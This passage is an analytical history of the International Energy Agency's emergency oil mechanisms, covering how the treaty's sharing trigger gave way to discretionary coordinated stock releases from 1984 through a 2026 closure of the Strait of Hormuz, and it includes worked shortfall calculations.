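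Bohi and Toman took this concern seriously, especially about the smaller members, but thought the temptation to free-ride had limits. The United States held most of the government-owned oil, and the larger allies would harm themselves if they undermined an American release. Bohi and Toman also cited studies finding that the United States, West Germany and Japan would each benefit from building larger stocks whatever the others did. Governments had not acted on those studies, which suggests that they judged their interests differently or did not want to spend the money.

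The American position on stocks fit the narrow view of the treaty that GAO's *Energy* (1984) reported to Congress that March, which was that sharing was only for sudden and severe crises. A joint procedure for selling stocks would cover the many other crises without requiring the United States to send its allies oil under the treaty's formula.

Within a year, Washington weakened its own case when the administration proposed in February 1985 to save money by filling the reserve to only 489 million barrels instead of the planned 750 million. GAO calculated that 489 million barrels would replace 101 days of net imports in 1985, but only 56 days by 1995 if imports grew as forecast. It warned that the proposal might make other members less willing to build up expensive stocks of their own.

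### How a coordinated release works

The Board's decision of 11 July 1984 created the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM), largely at American urging. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Board's chairman determines that the world has suffered, or is about to suffer, a "significant net loss" of oil, after counting what other producers could add.
2. The Board meets promptly to assess the disruption, including its causes, its likely duration and the stocks available.
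3. Countries that have enough oil in storage consult each other about how much to release, for how long and by what method. They try to reach a consensus on what each will do "by national decision".
4. The Board takes an overall decision, in which every member has to contribute something. Some release stocks, while others may restrain demand or take other measures.

The last step was the compromise between Washington and its allies. According to an IEA press release of October 1984, countries could use stocks, demand restraint, fuel switching or a combination of these. The third step was open to all OECD countries, so France could take part without joining the agency. *IEA Executive Director Describes Oil Stock draw Agreement*, an article in the oil industry newsletter MEES, reports that Helga Steeg, Lantzke's successor, called the agreement a "major extension" of the agency's ability to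 deal with disruptions.

GAO was more cautious, describing the decision as in one respect "more of an agreement on procedures than on substantive actions", because no country had committed to releasing any oil. Only a few had said they were willing to. The members had also asked for studies of how much of their stocks they could actually use, which GAO expected to take at least another year.

CERM brought back the political decision that the treaty was designed to remove. According to its text, nobody can determine the timing, size, rate and duration of a release before the disruption has happened. Governments therefore have to decide these during the crisis, because the oil belongs either to them or to companies that need their permission to use it. They now have to agree before there is a response, whereas under the treaty they had to gather votes to prevent one.

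A government that opposes a coordinated release can refuse to release its own oil, but it cannot stop the others from releasing theirs. In 1973 it could have blocked the OECD's sharing plan, which required a unanimous vote. Members also gave up less in a coordinated release than they would have by sharing oil, because a release does not send oil from one member to another. Governments sell or lend the oil on the market, or let companies use oil that they would otherwise have to keep. An embargoed country can buy some of this oil like anyone else, but it has no claim to a share.

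The decision left the treaty in force, and both systems existed for the next decade. The Board tested CERM early in 1988 and adopted an operating manual for it that September. When the members made their first joint release, in January 1991, they used a plan based on CERM but did not call it CERM.

### Stocks first, even above 7 percent

In 1984 the members had already described CERM as suitable for disruptions "whether or not sufficient to activate" sharing. On 22 February 1995 the Board decided which system should normally come first, and presented this as a policy decision. According to an official explanation published in March, the decision did not change the treaty or the sharing system, which members would activate "if the circumstances warrant".

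The decision does this in two paragraphs. Under one of them, when a disruption reaches the treaty's threshold, the Board "would normally first give consideration" to a step-by-step process. This process would give stock releases, demand restraint and other measures an adequate opportunity to take full effect, while preparations for oil sharing continued in case it proved necessary.

The Board's policy could not by itself keep the sharing system inactive. Once the Secretariat had made a finding, stopping sharing still required the large majority set by the treaty.

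The other paragraph deals with this problem because it concerns the Secretariat's finding. When the Secretariat reports on whether a disruption reaches the threshold, it "should include full consideration" of any stock release, demand restraint or complementary measure that the Board may decide on under CERM. If the Secretariat subtracts these measures from the loss, the calculated shortage can fall below 7 percent before any oil has left storage.

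Suppose again that the members normally consume 40 mb/d and that a war cuts their supply by 9 percent. They plan to release 1 mb/d from their stocks, all of it to buyers in member countries.

| mb/d | Release not counted | Release counted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal supplies | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Supply after the loss | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Planned release | – | 1.0 |
| Disrupted supplies | 36.4 | 37.4 |
| Shortfall | 3.6 (9 percent) | 2.6 (6.5 percent) |
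| Trigger condition met | Yes | No |

Any release of more than 0.8 mb/d would be enough to avoid a finding. In this crisis, the treaty would have obliged members to cut consumption by 7 percent, or 2.8 mb/d, and to cover the remaining 0.8 mb/d from their reserves. Under the 1995 policy, members can avoid the compulsory cut by releasing slightly more stored oil than that. Consumers would still be 2.6 mb/d short, and rising prices would determine who went without unless governments agreed on demand restraint or companies drew on their own stocks.

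If a third of the released oil went to other countries, the members would have to raise their release to more than 1.2 mb/d. Larger releases could hide much larger losses. The January 1991 plan was for 2.5 mb/d, mostly from stocks. In this example, a plan of that size would reduce a 13 percent loss, which is above the treaty's higher threshold, to less than 7 percent.

One can reasonably argue that stock releases should count as supply, because stored oil runs engines as well as imported oil does. A country that receives 93.5 percent of its normal supply is equally short whether or not some of that oil came from storage. The treaty would not have helped a group that had lost 6.5 percent of its supply without releasing any stocks.

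However, a release of 1 mb/d for 60 days would use 60 million barrels of stocks. If the war continued after that, the 9 percent loss would return, and members would start sharing with smaller reserves than if they had begun two months earlier. The decision does not specify how long a planned release must last before the Secretariat may count it.

The paragraph also does not prescribe a calculation. "Full consideration" might only require the Secretariat to report the loss both with and without the planned measures. The lack of a formula matters particularly for demand restraint, which reduces demand but adds nothing to supply, and the treaty's threshold is based on supply. The Secretariat is also to consider planned measures when judging whether it can anticipate "a resumption of sufficient supply", which had been a reason not to activate sharing since Lantzke's letter of 1980. A large stock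 release might therefore count as the end of the emergency, which would give the Secretariat another way to avoid a finding.

The treaty had always allowed the Board to reject or postpone sharing, but the Board was meant to do so only by a large majority, and after a neutral official had measured the loss. Since 1995, a stock release that governments are still discussing can affect that measurement. If the Secretariat then made no finding, a member that disagreed would need a majority to vote for sharing.

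### From release to sharing

The formula for supply rights assumes full reserves. If stock releases were not enough and oil sharing began, a country that had already released a lot of oil would therefore have to contribute as much as one that had released none. Members who expected this might hold back in the first weeks of a crisis, when a release was supposed to work best.

The members had noticed the problem by 1982. Craig Bamberger, the agency's former legal counsel, writes in *Supplement to Volumes I, II & III* (2004) that the Secretariat proposed several ways to adjust the formula, but governments could not agree on any. In 1984 they left it to the Board to clarify the matter in each CERM decision. In 1995 the Board asked the Standing Group on Emergency Questions to examine it again, and the discussions were difficult.

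By 2001 the delegates to that committee had settled on a few guidelines. The Board would fix the base period for consumption when it agreed on a release, and would keep using it if sharing followed. A country that thought it had borne an unfair burden could ask the executive director for a remedy. The members later decided that the Board did not need to do anything more. More than twenty years after the question arose, there was still no formula that guaranteed compensation to a country that released its oil first.

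The new approach also depended on stocks that some members did not have. In June 1995, four months after giving stocks priority, the Board noted that six countries held less than the 90 days' worth the treaty required, and by April 2000 the number had risen to eight. The United States and Germany sold government oil in 1996 and 1997 to raise money for their budgets, and the executive director criticised both in public. The Board wrote to the governments that held too little and, after long discussion, agreed on little more than closer monitoring and reports to ministers. The duty to hold stocks applied at all times without a trigger, yet several governments failed to meet it for years.

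According to a pamphlet by the IEA (2012), the share of members' total stocks owned by governments and public agencies rose from 24 percent in 1984 to over 37 percent. These publicly owned stocks held 1.5 billion barrels, which could have supplied 2 million barrels per day for more than two years.

Until 1998, American law gave oil companies antitrust protection for helping the IEA to share oil, but not for advising it on stock releases. The administration had asked Congress to extend the protection, but unrelated disputes over the same law delayed the change.

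### Plans made in advance

Members soon found that deciding everything during a crisis had drawbacks, and from 1999 they prepared some releases beforehand. The first plan covered the risk that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their software could not handle the date. Some delegations did not want to plan for a disruption whose nature they could not know, so the members agreed on a "reference case" of up to 2 mb/d and calculated each country's share. The executive director could start the release after consulting governments, which would then have a binding obligation to contribute. The Board would meet in the first week of January to review the decision. The computers caused no serious disruption, and the director did not use the plan.

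After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IEA's executive director, Robert Priddle, sent members a draft plan on 21 September for releasing 2 mb/d for 14 days. Some governments had doubts about when a release would be justified, so a second draft let any member opt out before the release began. On 28 September Priddle wrote that the plan would count as adopted unless somebody objected by noon on 2 October. Nobody objected, but oil prices then fell and the members never used this plan either.

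The committee that reviewed the episode concluded that a response had to be fast and unanimous, and that opt-outs weakened solidarity. In October 2002 the Board replaced the plan with the Initial Contingency Response Plan, which has two stages. The executive director first makes an "initial assessment" that a release may be needed and consults governments. If there is no "adverse reaction" questioning the need for the release or its effectiveness, the director issues a notice of activation with each country's contribution. The Board meets within days to review the decision, or to make one if the director has not acted.

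The five procedures start in different ways, and they treat disagreement differently:

| Procedure | Who starts it | If governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing system, 1974 | Secretariat, at a 7 percent loss | Sharing begins unless a large majority blocks it |
| Decision of December 1981 | Board, if serious economic damage threatens | The Board has met, but need not act |
| CERM, 1984 | Board's chairman, after a significant net loss | Each country decides about its own stocks |
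| Plan of September 2001 | Executive director | Members that object can opt out |
| Plan of October 2002 | Executive director | A serious objection can prevent activation |

The 2002 plan restored part of the founders' design. An international official starts the process, the amounts are prepared in advance, and the release goes ahead unless governments object. But the official acts on an overall judgement of the market instead of a percentage shortfall in supply, and a government needs much less support to stop the plan than it needed to block a finding under the original design. Bamberger does not specify how many objections would be enough to stop the plan.

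Priddle's successor, Claude Mandil, made an initial assessment when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. He never issued the notice, because producing countries supplied enough oil. So the flexible procedure also stopped short of activation the first time someone started it, though in this case because there was no shortage.

The IEA still uses the 2002 plan in its training exercises. According to the IEA's current description of its procedure, the Secretariat estimates how much oil the market has lost, how much companies hold in storage and how much producers could add at short notice. The Secretariat may recommend a collective action if the disruption is large enough to affect global energy markets significantly. The agency expects the consultation to take a couple of days.

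The sharing system remained available on paper, and a factsheet by the IEA (2005) still listed taking part in oil allocation among members' commitments in a severe disruption. But the agency was becoming less able to run it. In the 1990s, companies and governments with tight budgets became reluctant to hold another full test of allocation. A smaller exercise in 1998 rehearsed both systems, with a simulated loss that grew past 7 percent, but some participants thought it had not tested important parts of the procedure. Companies outside the IEA's reporting group supplied 46 percent of members' oil by 1995, up from 39 percent during the Gulf crisis, so the Secretariat received less of its data directly.

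### Why governments preferred to decide each time

Speed was one of the three main reasons governments and the Secretariat gave for preferring discretion. The 2012 pamphlet states that members can complete their consultation within 24 hours if necessary. The treaty allows up to 23 days for sharing to begin, and redirected cargoes would take weeks more to arrive. But comparing 24 hours with 23 days sets the best case for discretion against the worst case for the treaty. In September 2001 the members took eleven days to adopt a plan, even though no supply had been lost and there was not yet any need to release stocks. A finding under the treaty would have become final in eight days. Discretion is faster when governments agree, and the advantage of stocks is mostly how soon the oil can reach the market.

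They also argued that a response should fit the circumstances, which nobody can know in advance. This is a sound objection to applying the treaty's formula to every shortage, as Sweden's case had shown, but a weaker reason for leaving the whole response undecided. The plans of 1999 and 2001 fixed an initial amount and let the Board adjust it later, so members could evidently commit to a first step without knowing what the crisis would look like.

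Their remaining reason was the effect on buyers. In Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role* (1999), Priddle explained that the agency now relied less on formal measures early in a crisis, and that stocks were the mainstay of the system, "for they reassure". Traders can see how much extra oil is coming, and knowing that governments are able to release it may itself discourage panic. Sharing would have moved existing oil between countries, which reassures buyers less. This is a strong argument for holding and using stocks, but it does not require governments to decide on each release separately. Traders might be more confident of a mandatory release.

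The IEA history acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback. Because CERM requires a political decision, it "excludes the 'fail-safe' activation feature" of the sharing system. The history treats the loss as tolerable because every member has committed itself to do something in a CERM response, and because the sharing system, with its fail-safe, is still available for the most serious disruptions.

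Neither reason is very reassuring. The commitment applies only once the Board has decided on a response, and it does not specify an amount. The 1995 policy made a finding less likely even in a serious disruption, while members were losing practice in carrying out the steps a finding would require. The risk is greatest for a country that exporters single out, which is the case the founders designed the selective trigger to handle. Other members may see no shortage worth releasing stocks for. If they do release some, the embargoed country still has to outbid other buyers for the oil.

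## Stock releases from 1991 to 2022

The flexible procedures had their first serious test in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The members did not jointly release oil for more than five months, and then acted on a plan that was neither a fixed rule nor improvised.

### The Board waits

Four days after the invasion of 2 August, the United Nations Security Council banned imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait. According to the IEA history, this removed 4.3 mb/d of oil from the market, and about two-thirds of the loss fell directly on IEA members.

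The loss was close to the general trigger before replacement oil is counted. Members had bought 11.4 percent of their imports from the two countries, and the history's figures on stocks imply that net imports covered about two-thirds of consumption, so the loss was roughly 7.5 percent of consumption. The Secretariat usually assumed proportional losses, which would have given about 6.5 percent because the world was using around 66 mb/d. If other producers had not filled the gap, the choice of method could have decided whether there was a finding.

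The Governing Board met on 9 August and concluded that "sufficient oil supplies are currently available". It expected other exporters to raise production and thought high stocks would cover any remaining gap. It therefore used neither the sharing system nor CERM. It only asked companies to avoid abnormal purchases and consumers to show restraint.

Spot prices doubled within two months, compared with seven months in the Iranian crisis. The average price of members' imports rose from $16 a barrel in July to $34 in October. Some of this increase might have happened anyway, since OPEC had agreed just before the invasion to limit production and aim for $21. Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, later said there was no actual or imminent shortage in those months that could have justified emergency measures. Buyers feared further losses in the Gulf, and other producers had almost no spare capacity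 left.

The Board was right by the agency's own standard, because supplies proved sufficient and members' stocks in January were higher than a year earlier. But those high stocks suggest that governments could safely have released some oil while prices were doubling. The best argument for waiting was that a war might spread to Saudi Arabia, and members would then have needed all their stocks.

### A plan ready before the war

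In September the Board told governments to make all the decisions needed for an immediate response, and asked its emergency committee to estimate what each country could contribute. By December every member was ready to respond.

On 11 January 1991, four days before the United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, the Board adopted a plan to make 2.5 mb/d available if fighting broke out. All 21 members took part, along with Finland, France and Iceland, which were not members at the time. The plan gave each country a figure. These were the largest contributions:

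| Thousand barrels per day | Stocks | Demand restraint | Other measures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,125 | 0 | 0 | 1,125 |
| Japan | 350 | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| Germany | 169 | 18 | 0 | 187 |
| Italy | 74 | 24 | 32 | 130 |
| France | 59 | 58 | 9 | 126 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Canada | no breakdown | no breakdown | no breakdown | 115 |
| All 24 countries | 1,987 | 314 | 80 | 2,500 |

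The totals for each type of measure exclude Canada. The mix of measures reflects the 1984 compromise, since the United States offered only stocks and Spain and Sweden offered only demand restraint.

The executive director, Helga Steeg, would start the plan by notifying governments that it was needed, after "prompt and wide-ranging consultations" with them. The measures then had to start taking effect within 15 days. The Board would meet within ten days of the notice to make any changes.

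The air campaign against Iraq began on 17 January. Steeg consulted the participants at length by telephone and gave notice the same day. She told the press that the oil market was "comfortably supplied" and that the agency had no price target. It wanted to prevent a panic.

This plan fell between the treaty's rule and case-by-case discretion. As in the sharing system, members had agreed on their national contributions beforehand, so they did not have to negotiate them after the war had begun. But no measurement could trigger the plan. Although the Board had named the event it was preparing for, Steeg still had to judge whether that event called for a release, and she was free to wait, unlike the Secretariat under the treaty.

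Governments also had less to fear from this plan than from the treaty. It covered a single event that they expected within weeks, and they could revise it almost immediately. Each government knew what it would contribute and had chosen the measures itself. The start of a war is much easier to recognise than a 7 percent shortfall.

The consultation was a possible weak point because the Board's decision did not specify what Steeg should do if a government objected, and without the United States the plan would have lost 45 percent of its oil. The IEA history records no objection.

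The plan is also hard to reconcile with the agency's principle of responding only to physical shortages. The Board held back in August after 4.3 mb/d of supply was lost, yet members released stocks in January, when oil was plentiful. In December 1991 the Board still declared that the crisis had "vindicated" its criterion, an actual or imminent loss of supply. A further loss was a reasonable fear when the fighting started, because Saudi Arabia was vulnerable, but traders had feared much the same thing since August.

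### Military success and the price of oil

The United States offered more than 4 million tons of crude, or about 30 million barrels, and Germany's stockholding body offered 650,000 tons of refined products. Companies bought about half of each. Japan lowered the stocks that companies had to hold by four days' worth of imports, which freed another 1.4 million tons for them to use.

Huggins argued that the amount on offer mattered more than the amount delivered, because it reassured traders. This is plausible but hard to test, because oil would have remained unsold whether the offer calmed the market or the market never needed it.

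Oil prices fell steeply after the war began. The IEA's emergency committee acknowledged that the Allied military advantage, which was clear within hours, had "a decisive effect on markets", but it also credited the plan with "a significant calming effect". Because Steeg gave notice on the first day of the war, comparing prices before and after cannot separate the plan's effect from that of the military advantage. Higher OPEC production was also pushing prices down.

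Kilian and Zhou (2019), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, tried to isolate the effect of releases on oil prices with a statistical model of the world oil market. In *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?*, they used monthly data from 1977 to 2018 to separate changes in the American reserve that were responses to market conditions from those that were not, then simulated how the second kind affected the price. They estimate that the releases between October 1990 and April 1991 lowered the price by about 6 percent, or less than $2 a barrel.

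The oil itself therefore seems to have made little difference. But the estimate does not isolate the other countries' contributions. It also relies on changes in the reserve, so it could miss much of the reassurance Huggins described. The Board ended the plan on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped.

### Speed and size compared

The members made four more joint releases before 2026. The table compares them with the first.

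| Release | Oil lost at the peak | Share of world supply | Days from disruption to decision | Oil made available | Estimated effect on crude price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991, Gulf War | 4.3 mb/d | 6.5% | 162 to the plan, 168 to the notice | 2.5 mb/d | −$2 |
| September 2005, Hurricane Katrina | 1.5 mb/d | 2% | 4 | 60 million barrels | −$3 |
| June 2011, Libya | 1.6 mb/d | 2% | about 120 | 60 million barrels | −$12 |
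| March 2022, Ukraine | 7.9 mb/d of exports at risk | 8% at risk | 5 | 62.7 million barrels | no separate estimate |
| April 2022, Ukraine | 2.8 mb/d (estimate at the time) | 3% | 36 | 120 million barrels | −$7 to −$18 |

The losses up to 2011 come from the IEA's 2012 pamphlet. The shares are approximate and assume world supply of 66, 84, 89 and 100 mb/d in the four crises. The price effects up to 2011 are Kilian and Zhou's estimates for American oil alone. The 2022 price effect is an official American estimate for petrol, converted into dollars per barrel of crude, and it includes US oil sold outside the joint release.

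### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina hit the US Gulf Coast in late August 2005 and stopped 1.5 mb/d of oil production and 2 mb/d of refining. All 26 members agreed on a response by 2 September, and the IEA (2007) later presented the response as proof that the agency could act "effectively and decisively". The case was unusually easy, because everybody could see the damage and the United States, which had lost the oil, had the most votes and the largest reserve of any member.

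However, much of the American oil was crude, while drivers were short of petrol because the hurricane had closed refineries. The refineries still running had enough crude. Kilian and Zhou report that the United States offered 30 million barrels of crude for sale and that companies bought only 11 million. Other members' stocks were more useful, since almost half of the emergency oil in the joint release was refined products, according to an IEA pamphlet.

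Hurricanes Gustav and Ike had similar effects in 2008, but the members took no action. According to an IEA presentation, this was because market conditions were different and better preparation was expected to speed recovery. A fixed threshold would have treated 2008 like the earlier case, so this is a fair example of how discretion can work well.

### Four months over Libya

The 2011 release showed the weakness of relying on discretion. Violence shut down Libya's output of about 1.5 mb/d in late February (Associated Press, 2011), but the members did not agree on a release until 23 June. In its announcement, the IEA (2011) estimated that the market had lost 132 million barrels by the end of May, more than twice the amount the members were about to release.

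*Lessons Learned From the 2011 Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* (Clayton, 2012), a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the diplomacy that preceded the release. American officials began lobbying for it in March and at first met "nothing but resistance", according to a former official. Talks among the IEA members had begun by late April. In May President Obama telephoned the rulers of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait and sent a secret delegation to the Gulf. OPEC met in June but did not agree to raise its production quotas, and the IEA members announced the release two weeks later. Their decision was unanimous, but a French official told Reuters that Germany and Italy had not been much in favour.

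By then many people doubted that there was still an emergency. Guy Caruso, an analyst in Washington, pointed out that the market had had months to rearrange its supplies, and most refiners he had talked to seemed to have enough oil. Some American politicians called the release an attempt to please voters, and some OPEC countries called it unnecessary, according to Ifri's *A Look at the IEA 2011 Release of Strategic Oil Reserves* (2011). The agency had encouraged such suspicions by mentioning the "fragile global economic recovery" in its announcement. Nunez (2011), in *Sour Reactions to the IEA's Oil Release*, noticed that the agency's published questions and answers used the same sentence to explain why it was acting now and to answer whether the release was really about prices.

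The shortage was real, but it mainly affected light, low-sulphur crude. Libya exported this type, and many European refineries could not process the heavier Saudi oil that might have replaced it. According to Ifri, European refineries were running at over 85 percent of capacity in December 2010 and under 80 percent by April. European crude stocks were already well below normal in March, so the evidence for a release was available about three months before the members agreed on one.

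The IEA argued in its defence that summer demand would worsen the shortage and that stocks should only cover the gap until other producers delivered more. Asking producers first makes sense because they can keep pumping, while a reserve runs out. But in March Saudi Arabia had offered blends closer to Libyan crude, and refiners had shown little interest. Clayton thinks an earlier release might have limited the rise in prices that spring. The delay also helped critics who saw Libya as a pretext, and rumours about the negotiations may have made prices more volatile.

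The treaty's trigger would not have helped, because the loss was only about 2 percent of world supply, but a lower threshold might have. If the members had agreed beforehand to release stocks whenever the world lost 1 mb/d for 30 days, they would have started around the end of March. However, the rule would probably also have triggered releases during Iraq's suspension of exports in 2001, the Venezuelan strike of 2002–03 and the Iraq war of 2003. The IEA puts their peak losses at 2.1 to 2.6 mb/d, and the members got through all three without a joint release.

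Each government had also chosen its own contribution, which made the release less effective. About a third of the oil was refined products, and European governments released most of these by letting companies hold smaller stocks. Clayton argues that this achieved little, because European refiners already held more than the required amount and were earning little or nothing on what they refined. The United States, by contrast, sold all 30.6 million barrels of the light crude it offered. American refiners then imported less West African oil, which left more for Europe.

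The price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by 6 percent on the day of the announcement and another 2 percent the next day. Within two weeks it was $4 higher than on announcement day. Share prices rose over the same period, so greater optimism about the economy explains at least part of the rebound. The IEA (2011) reviewed the release after 30 days, concluded that it had "largely achieved its aims", and did not ask for another.

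Kilian and Zhou estimate that the American oil lowered the price by about 11 percent, or $12, over four months. Clayton agrees that the release relieved the shortage, but thinks that slower economic growth, higher Saudi production and the recovery of Libyan output probably did more to lower prices in the second half of the year.

### Two releases for Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and IEA ministers agreed on a stock release on 1 March, although no supply loss had been measured. Russia was the world's largest oil exporter, selling about 5 mb/d of crude and 2.85 mb/d of refined products, and companies' stocks were at their lowest since 2014. According to the IEA, the ministers wanted to tell the market that there would be "no shortfall".

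IEA member governments agreed on the total first and the national contributions afterwards, the reverse of the 1991 procedure. This allowed them to agree on a total quickly, but meeting it then depended on what each government chose to offer. According to the IEA, the offers reached 61.7 million barrels within days, slightly more than the 60 million announced.

The release of 60 million barrels, or 2 mb/d for 30 days, was the same size as in 2005 and 2011, although the possible loss was about five times as large. The daily rate also matched the one in the contingency plans members had drawn up from 1999 onwards. The members seem to have chosen a familiar number that everybody could accept quickly, rather than working out how much oil the market needed.

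The first release was not enough. On 31 March the United States announced that it would sell 180 million barrels from its reserve over six months, and the other members agreed to a second joint release the next day. By then, Russia had lost an estimated 2.8 mb/d of crude production, according to S&P Global's *IEA agrees second emergency stock release; to publish details 'early next week'* (2022). Some days later, the IEA confirmed that members had committed 120 million barrels. About half of this was oil that the United States had already decided to sell.

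Two US Treasury officials, Harris and Wolfram (2022), estimated in *The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* that the American sale and 60 million barrels from other members together lowered American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. This corresponds to about $7 to $18 per barrel of crude. The range comes from different assumptions about how much consumption rises when prices fall. The releases added 1.33 mb/d, or about 1.3 percent of world supply. If consumption rises by 0.2 percent for every 1 percent fall in price, the price has to fall by almost 7 percent for consumers to use the extra oil. If it rises by only 0.08 percent, the price has to fall by about 17 percent. A second method, based on the total change in stocks, gave a reduction of 38 cents a gallon.

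Both officials worked for the administration that had ordered the sale. To simplify, they assumed that producers would not pump less when the price fell and that refiners would pass on all of the savings. They also left out a 17-million-barrel increase in private American stocks, which would have offset a little of the release. An outside analyst quoted in E&E News' *Biden's use of oil reserves overshadows past presidents* found the results reasonable but called some of the assumptions "fairly heroic".

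The estimated price reductions for 2011 and 2022 are hard to reconcile. The American sale in 2022 was six times as large as the one in 2011 and about twice as fast. Yet the Treasury's highest estimate for the American oil alone is equivalent to about $14 a barrel, only slightly more than the $12 that Kilian and Zhou found for 2011. It is reasonable to conclude that the releases lowered prices, but not to rely on any particular estimate of how much.

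Governments can also use this discretion to sell oil when there is no shortage. According to GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), the United States has released more than 500 million barrels from its reserve since 1985. Nearly 70 percent of the releases took place between 2014 and 2025. Only a little more than half of the oil released was for emergencies. Congress ordered some of the other sales to raise money, which left less oil in storage for the next crisis.

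## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and tanker traffic almost stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The strait had carried about 20 mb/d of crude and refined products, nearly a fifth of the world's supply. In March, exports through it averaged 2.3 mb/d. The March edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. One could argue that the general trigger went unused in earlier crises because the members as a group had lost too little oil, but that explanation is much harder to defend for 2026.

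### No public sign of a finding

The IEA's announcements from March to mid-October describe a stock release but do not mention a finding by the Secretariat, a member's request for one, or any allocation of oil under the treaty. *Statement by IEA Executive Director Fatih Birol*, from 10 March, reports that G7 energy ministers had discussed "all the available options" and gives a release of emergency stocks as an example. Those options could have included oil sharing, but the statement is not evidence that anyone proposed it.

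Activating sharing would have required 32 governments to order cuts in consumption, which would have been hard to miss. The members therefore almost certainly did not activate it up to mid-October, but the record does not cover the weeks after that. A request for activation is easier to keep quiet, although Sweden's in 1979 became public almost at once. The Secretariat may also have calculated the shortfall in 2026 and told only governments.

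### 400 million barrels

On 11 March, eleven days into the war, the members agreed unanimously to make 400 million barrels available, more than three times the size of the second release of 2022. Without waiting for the other members, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had announced that the country would "act first" and release reserves as early as 16 March, according to AOG Digital's *IEA Unleashes Record 400M Barrel Oil Stockpile Release Amid Iran War Disruptions*.

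As in 2022, the total came before the national contributions. Regional figures from the IEA (2026) add up to 412 million barrels offered by 15 March. A later IEA (2026) list gives 426 million barrels, from 30 of the 32 members. Canada and Mexico offered extra production instead of stocks. The table compares the largest contributions with each country's consumption in February.

| Country | Contribution, million barrels | Days of its own consumption |
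|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | 8 |
| Japan | 79.8 | 24 |
| Canada | 23.6 | 10 |
| Korea | 22.5 | 9 |
| Germany | 19.5 | 10 |
| France | 14.6 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | 10 |
| All members | 426 | 9 |

Most of the large members offered about the same amount relative to their size. Japan, which depends heavily on Gulf oil, offered more than twice as much by that measure. The treaty's formula would very probably have entitled Japan to receive oil, but in the collective action most of its contribution went to its own refiners and fuel companies.

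The oil reached buyers more slowly than the headline suggested. According to the IEA's April 2026 *Oil Market Report*, deliveries from the American reserve began only in the last week of March. By then, the United States had offered 96 million barrels as loans, which companies repay in oil, and had awarded contracts for about 55 million. Governments in Europe and Asia had made another 73 million barrels available by letting companies hold smaller stocks. That oil was already in the companies' tanks, and they decided when to use it.

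Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace* reports that members had released about 164 million barrels by mid-May, or about 2.5 million barrels a day since the decision. The total had reached 325 million by 7 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026), so the average rate after mid-May fell to about 1.1 million barrels a day. By comparison, the May edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) puts Gulf producers' lost output at more than a billion barrels by that month. The agency had described the release in March as a "stop-gap measure".

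### The group's shortfall

The IEA has not published a calculation of the members' shortfall under the treaty, but its monthly estimates are good enough for an approximate one. It depends on these assumptions:

- OECD consumption in 2025, which was 45.9 mb/d, stands in for the members' normal supplies. A few OECD countries are not IEA members, but this matters little because the calculation uses proportions. Consumption in 2024 was practically the same, so the exact base period doesn't matter either.
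- World supply in February stands in for the forecast of what the world would have produced without the war.
- The members lose the same proportion of their supply as the world does, as in the Secretariat's usual method.

World oil supply fell by 10.1 mb/d in March. OGN's *IEA warns of oil market deficit amid Mideast disruption* (2026) reports, from the agency's figures, that April supply was 12.8 mb/d below February's level. Biller's *IEA June 2026 Oil market report* (2026) reports that May supply was 13.6 mb/d below the pre-war level. These losses are net of the extra oil that producers elsewhere pumped.

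The world had a surplus of oil before the war. February's supply was about 3 mb/d higher than average consumption in 2025, so the first part of the loss removed that surplus. The table gives the shortfall with and without an allowance for this. The last two rows subtract 2.5 mb/d of released stocks, on the further assumption that all of it went to members.

| Estimated shortfall of the group | March | April | May |
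|---|---|---|---|
| World supply, mb/d | 97.0 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| No allowance for the surplus | 9.4% | 11.9% | 12.6% |
| With an allowance for the surplus | 7.0% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| No allowance, after stock releases | 4.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With an allowance, after stock releases | 1.6% | 3.4% | 4.0% |

Excluding stock releases, the group meets the 7 percent condition in all three months, though only narrowly in March if the surplus is counted. If the surplus is not counted, the May shortfall also exceeds the treaty's higher threshold of 12 percent. Including stock releases, the shortfall stays below 7 percent in five of the six cases. The 1995 policy tells the Secretariat to consider planned releases when it reports on a disruption, so it could have determined whether the 7 percent condition was met. For March, this would have meant counting oil that was mostly still in storage.

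Members' shortfall also depends on who bought the released oil. If it was distributed worldwide in proportion to consumption, members received only 44 percent of it, and the releases reduced their shortfall by 2.4 percentage points instead of 5.4. The May figures would then be 10.2 percent without the allowance for the surplus and 7.0 percent with it.

The Secretariat didn't have to wait for the final March figures, because the treaty also covers losses that members can reasonably expect. On 12 March, the day after the release decision, the agency forecast that world supply would fall by 8 mb/d that month. This was 7.5 percent of February's supply, or 5 percent after allowing for the surplus. If the Secretariat had made a finding that day, the Governing Board would have had until 20 March to block it, and members would have had to carry out the measures by 4 April.

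The weakest assumption is that members lost supply in proportion to their consumption. The threshold, 7 percent of their consumption, is 3.2 mb/d. To stay below it in May, members would have had to bear less than a quarter of the world's loss, or less than a third of the loss after subtracting the surplus, although they use 44 percent of the world's oil. This is possible, because the deepest early cuts in consumption came in the Middle East and Asia, and rich countries can outbid poor ones. In May the IEA expected OECD consumption to fall by only 0.93 mb/d, or 2 percent, in the second quarter (Oil & Gas Journal, 2026). But the treaty's general trigger depends on supply, and the fall in consumption understates the loss of supply when countries are drawing on their stocks.

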